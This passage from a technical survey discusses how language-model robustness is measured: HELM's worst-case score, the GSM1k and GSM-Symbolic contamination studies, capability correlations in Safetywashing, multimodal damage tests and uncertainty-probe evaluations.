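*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison known as HELM, left out distribution shift because measuring it requires labelled domains and information about each model's training data. HELM instead tests whether a model still answers correctly after small changes that preserve the meaning, such as misspellings or different capitalization. The score counts only the worst result for each question:

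robustness = average over questions of ( lowest score on any version of the question )

Suppose every question comes in three versions and a model is right 90% of the time on each. If its errors fall at random, its worst-case score, the share of questions it gets right in all three versions, is 0.9³, or 73%. If it always fails on the same questions, the score stays at 90%. Two equally accurate models can therefore differ by 17 points because one is more stable. The score also falls when a model is less accurate overall, so readers need the plain accuracy next to it. Adding versions can lower the score further. With ten, the model with random errors would score 35%.

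HELM calculates this score for 14 of its 16 main tasks. It leaves out the two summarization tasks because there is no general rule for how the reference text should change when the input does. A model could also score well by ignoring the changed words, so on two tasks HELM adds edits that change the right answer, such as turning a film review from praise into criticism. HELM describes both kinds of test as measuring "local" robustness, and a model that handles misspellings may still fail on an unfamiliar subject.

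### GSM1k: new problems for an old test

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By mid-2024, the top models scored above 95% on it, possibly because some had been trained on the test problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a new test built to match GSM8K, following the example of Recht and colleagues' ImageNet study.

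People wrote all the problems without help from a language model. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed a check in which a second person had to reach the same answer, and 1,375 passed a final audit. The researchers had asked for the same mix of solution lengths as in GSM8K. They then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched as well, which left 1,205. Three checks suggest that the two tests are about equally hard:

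- Nineteen people tried to pick out the one new problem among five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing.
- Fourteen people working against the clock solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models trained only on text from before 2021, had similar scores on both tests.

The third check addresses contamination most directly, because these models cannot have trained on GSM8K. But both are weak by later standards, so they had little accuracy to lose.

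The worst models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly every version of Phi and Mistral did worse on them, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. On tests of this size, chance alone could produce a gap of roughly three points for a model with about 80% accuracy, so a pattern across a model family is better evidence than a single small gap.

To see whether memory explained the gaps, Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model made the exact text of GSM8K's test problems. A model usually gives a higher probability to text it has trained on. This probability had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the size of the gap. (The paper also prints 0.36 as a squared correlation, which would imply a correlation of 0.6, but its other rank measure, 0.29, fits the lower figure better.)

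Leaked problems probably explain only part of the gap. Math-Shepherd, one of the most overfit models, assigned the test text a fairly low probability, while the Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data but showed almost no gap. Developers can also overfit to a benchmark without any leak, by training on similar problems or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on it. An overfit model could still have learned to solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on them but still solved more than half.

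### GSM-Symbolic: new numbers in old problems

Writing new problems takes a lot of work, so Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, altered existing ones. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times to make 50 test sets of 100 problems. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 did better on the original problems than on a typical set of variants. Changing only the names had a small effect, and changing the numbers had a larger one.

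Scores also varied between sets, with the best and worst more than 12 points apart for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign of fragile reasoning, but chance could produce gaps of this size. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, the best and worst of 50 such sets will typically differ by about 18 points. The expected gap is smaller if the model reliably solves some templates and fails others, but a gap of 12 or 15 points is still weak evidence of fragility.

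The fall in average accuracy is more informative. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the open models again. Their analysis allows each template to have its own difficulty, and in its fuller form also takes account of the size of the numbers:

log-odds of a right answer = template's baseline + v × (1 for a variant, 0 for an original) + g × number load

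The number load is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the problem. A problem with the numbers 40, 5 and 200 has a load of 1.6 + 0.7 + 2.3, or 4.6. If a variant uses 80, 25 and 600 instead, the load rises to 6.1. A negative v means the model does worse on variants even after the analysis accounts for larger numbers.

Before controlling for the size of the numbers, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the numbers in the original range, but Długosz and colleagues found that the variants contained systematically larger ones. Controlling for this difference removed the significant effect in half of the eight models. The effect also depended on the prompt. For five of the eight, it was not significant under any of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a short program instead of a written solution.

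The new analysis undermines the claim that language models in general get worse when the numbers in a problem change. But a non-significant result doesn't prove that a model lost no accuracy, especially with only 100 original problems.

Mirzadeh and colleagues found much larger losses, of up to 65%, when they added an irrelevant remark to each problem. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. This mistake shows distraction, and memorized answers can't explain it. Some other failures on altered problems are harder to interpret. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found problems on which all three of its solution methods failed in the same way, and suggests giving such problems to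 people to check whether the wording is ambiguous.

### Separating memory, wording and difficulty

A model may score lower on a new version of a test because it had memorized the old items, because the new wording confuses it, or because the new questions are harder. Each explanation needs its own comparison:

| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Memorized items | public problems against new ones that people find equally hard |
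| Sensitivity to wording | two wordings of the same unpublished problem |
| Harder questions | unpublished problems that differ only in number size or number of steps |

Rewording a public problem does not isolate sensitivity to wording, because the change may also stop the model from recognizing a memorized text. An invented example with four scores shows how to separate the two effects:

| | Original wording | New wording |
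|---|---|---|
| Public problems | 90% | 84% |
| New problems, equally hard | 85% | 83% |

The new wording lowers the score by 2 points on the new problems, where memory cannot help, and by 6 points on the public ones. The extra 4 points lost on the public problems therefore came from recognizing the exact text. With the new wording, the model still scores one point higher on the public problems than on the new ones, perhaps because it remembers how to solve the public ones. GSM1k provides only the comparison in the first column, and the names-only version of GSM-Symbolic provides only the one in the first row, so neither test alone can separate the effects of memory and wording.

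### How newer models do

The results for Phi-2, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o are now dated. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, describes GSM8K as saturated, with leading models scoring above 95%, and notes that language models have progressed from solving simple word problems to proving theorems. This progress is hard to reconcile with Mirzadeh and colleagues' hypothesis that such models are incapable of genuine logical reasoning. Ni still warns that a high GSM8K score can hide failures on slightly altered problems.

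Small models still lose accuracy on the variants. In *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026), every model scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. The paper introduces a training method that teaches models how the quantities in a problem depend on each other. Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.6% on GSM-Symbolic with this method, 70.7% after ordinary training on worked solutions, and 52.9% without either. The paper suggests that the new method makes models rely less on memorized patterns, but showing this would require comparing models with equal GSM8K scores.

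*A2RBench* (2026) tests stronger models on 1,054 automatically generated abstract reasoning puzzles. It compares the "seed" puzzles with altered versions and measures how much accuracy falls when unfamiliar symbols replace the usual ones.

| Model | Seed puzzles | Altered puzzles | Loss from new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.8% | 41.0% | 4.6 points |
| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 39.0% | 17.7 points |

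Neither model does worse on the altered puzzles, but GPT-5 loses almost four times as many points as Gemini 3 Pro when the symbols change. Their overall scores are two points apart, so general accuracy is unlikely to explain the difference. Memorization is also unlikely to explain it because the puzzles are new, which makes the result better evidence of sensitivity to notation than a reworded public test would be. Newer models have since replaced both.

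Models may train on a new test once it is published. For this reason, *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* recommends generating variants that have never been public. Zhang and colleagues initially kept GSM1k private but promised to release it by June 2025 at the latest, which would expose it to the same risk.

### General capability as the control

Researchers can also compare a model's robustness score with its general capability, which doesn't require knowing which test is in-distribution. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to examine whether benchmarks presented as safety measures, including robustness tests, mostly track general capability. If they do, a developer can present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

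Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including GSM8K and exam questions from many subjects.
2. Rescale each test so that the models' average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.
3. Find the weighted sum of the tests that varies most between models. This is the first principal component, and its value for a model is that model's capability score.
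4. Calculate the rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on a safety benchmark.

With only two tests, the weights might both be 0.71, because their squares must add up to 1. A model that scored one standard deviation above average on the first test and two above on the second would have a capability score of 0.71 × 1 + 0.71 × 2, or about 2.1. In the real data, the component accounted for 70.8% of the variation among chat models.

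The table gives the correlations for robustness tests. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model give harmful help it would normally refuse. For vision models, Ren and colleagues used ordinary ImageNet accuracy as the capability score.

| Robustness test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | questions written to fool earlier language models | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE | typos, replaced words and paraphrases | 0.66 |
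| AdvGLUE++ | stronger word changes | 0.46 |
| Human jailbreaks | prompts written by people | −0.31 |
| TAP | jailbreaks written by another model | −0.43 |
| GCG | jailbreaks with an optimized string of text | −0.28 |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 0.98 |
| PGD on ImageNet | pixel changes tailored to the classifier | −0.42 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. ANLI and ImageNet-A therefore rank models much as a capability test would, while the jailbreaks and PGD do not. AdvGLUE can also be compared with its unaltered questions, which had a correlation of 0.62 with capability. Adding typos and paraphrases therefore did not make the test any more distinct from general ability.

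For vision models, this control is the same clean accuracy that effective robustness uses. For language models it is less direct, because the capability score comes from 12 other tests, whereas clean accuracy on the same questions shows how much the alterations lower a model's accuracy. The result also describes a benchmark rather than individual models. A correlation of 0.98 means that ImageNet-A ranks models almost exactly as ImageNet does, but it does not show which models do better than their clean accuracy predicts. Researchers could find those models by fitting a line to the capability scores, but the answer would then depend on the choice of baseline models, as it does for effective robustness.

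The capability score can also be wrong. GSM8K is one of the 12 tests, so a model that has memorized its problems gets too high a score and may look less robust than it is. The average on a test may also depend too much on one topic. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, measured how evenly accuracy is spread over the topics within 19 tests. On uneven tests such as the medical test PubMedQA, average accuracy shifted substantially when they removed some over-represented questions.

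### Why a correlated measure can still matter

Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should focus less on properties that improve with capability anyway and more on those that will remain a problem in stronger models. They also point out that early work on corruptions included metrics that controlled for capability, but later studies shifted towards metrics that track it more closely. Hendrycks, who devised relative mCE with Dietterich, co-wrote the paper.

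This argument concerns where researchers should spend their time, but a user may still need the measurement. Suppose five models score 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% on questions full of typing errors, in exact order of capability. The rank correlation between score and capability is 1, yet even the best model fails on 40% of the questions. A hospital choosing a model needs to know that failure rate, whatever its cause. The correlation also describes only existing models. A new training method could raise capability without improving robustness, just as a new kind of image classifier could depart from the accuracy-on-the-line trend.

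Ren and colleagues argue that a measure that correlates with capability across models can still be useful for comparing methods on one model. The Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches the outcomes, had a correlation of about 0.96 with accuracy across chat models, but it may still isolate improvements in calibration when the model is held fixed. They doubt that researchers will keep to single-model comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular, and prefer measures that exclude capability by design. They also acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that gave out random scores would have a correlation near zero.

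### Damaged text, pictures and sound

Researchers can still create a synthetic shift without knowing a model's training data, because they have the undamaged original of every test item. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, did this for models that handle text, pictures and sound together. Their test, SCEval, has 273 questions and 14 kinds of damage at four severities. The damage includes deleted words, noisy pictures and muted stretches of sound, but no channel disappears completely. For types of damage with a random element, they make up to three variants and calculate two scores:

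drop = clean accuracy − average accuracy over the variants

worst-variant accuracy = lowest accuracy on any one variant

If a model's clean accuracy is 78% and its accuracy on three variants is 70%, 68% and 60%, the average drop is 12 points and the worst-variant accuracy is 60%. HELM's worst-case score is stricter because it uses the model's worst result across the versions of each question. A model that gets 60% or more on every variant could still have a much lower worst-case score if it fails on different questions each time.

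The table shows accuracy at the highest severity for five of the 14 models.

| Model | Clean | Deleted words | Noisy pictures | Muted sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2% | 72.6% | 73.6% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.4% | 67.0% | 62.8% | 71.0% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 74.5% | 63.1% | 65.4% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 73.6% | 64.1% | 70.4% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 64.2% | 53.8% | 48.8% | 55.1% |

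The six proprietary models averaged about 80% on clean inputs and the other eight about 69%. Noisy pictures lowered those averages by 11.6 and 11.3 points, so higher clean accuracy did not come with a clearly smaller drop. MiniCPM-o and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus allow a fairer comparison because their clean scores are nearly equal. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored five points higher on noisy pictures, but with 273 questions that gap could be partly chance.

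Some of the other drops in accuracy are probably too small. Annotators removed damaged pictures and sounds that they could no longer interpret, including 83% of the pictures with the heaviest blocking and 56% of the most heavily muted clips. The remaining questions were probably easier, but the comparison uses clean accuracy on all 273 questions. Calculating clean accuracy on only the remaining questions would remove this bias. Kang and colleagues treat the affected results as lower bounds on the loss.

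In tests that combined image and text damage, all 14 models did worse on very noisy pictures when the text was slightly damaged than when it was heavily damaged. The models may rely less on text that is obviously broken, but the experiment does not establish the cause. Averaging over severities, as mCE does, would hide this reversal.

### Uncertainty probes and the choice of shift

An uncertainty probe is a small model that reads a language model's internal signals to predict whether the language model's answer is reliable. Because researchers train the probe, they know which data are in-distribution for it even if the language model's training data are secret. Many papers make little use of this advantage. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) surveyed this literature in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* and found that 54% of papers tested only one type of shift, and that no two used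 the same combination of out-of-distribution datasets.

They then trained more than 2,000 probes on data that differed more and more from the test data. Their score depends on how quickly the remaining answers improve as one discards the answers that the probe trusts least:

score = (area for the probe − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order)

Each area is the area under a curve that plots average answer quality as more answers are discarded. A score of 1 means the probe orders the answers perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than chance. The table gives results for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B.

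| Method | Trained on the test's own dataset | Trained on a range of other datasets | Trained on one dataset from a different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Uhead, one layer | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Uhead, two layers | 0.63 | 0.15 | −0.36 |
| HUQ-SATMD | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Model's own probability for its answer | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The first three probes have the same in-distribution score, so that score can't explain why SAPLMA does so much better after the shift. Testing only one shift can be misleading. HUQ-SATMD looks fully robust in the middle column, where the training data include other datasets for the same task, but it loses more than half of its score in the last column.

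The model's own probability needs no training, so a change in training data cannot affect it. It beats every probe in the last column. In the survey, 46% of papers left out this kind of simple baseline, which can make a probe look more useful than it is. But the baseline fails on long answers, where it scored −0.01. Most probes trained on other datasets also scored close to zero there. The result depended partly on how Stacey and colleagues judged the answers. When they used another language model as the judge, the SAPLMA probe trained on other datasets scored 0.14 instead of 0.03.
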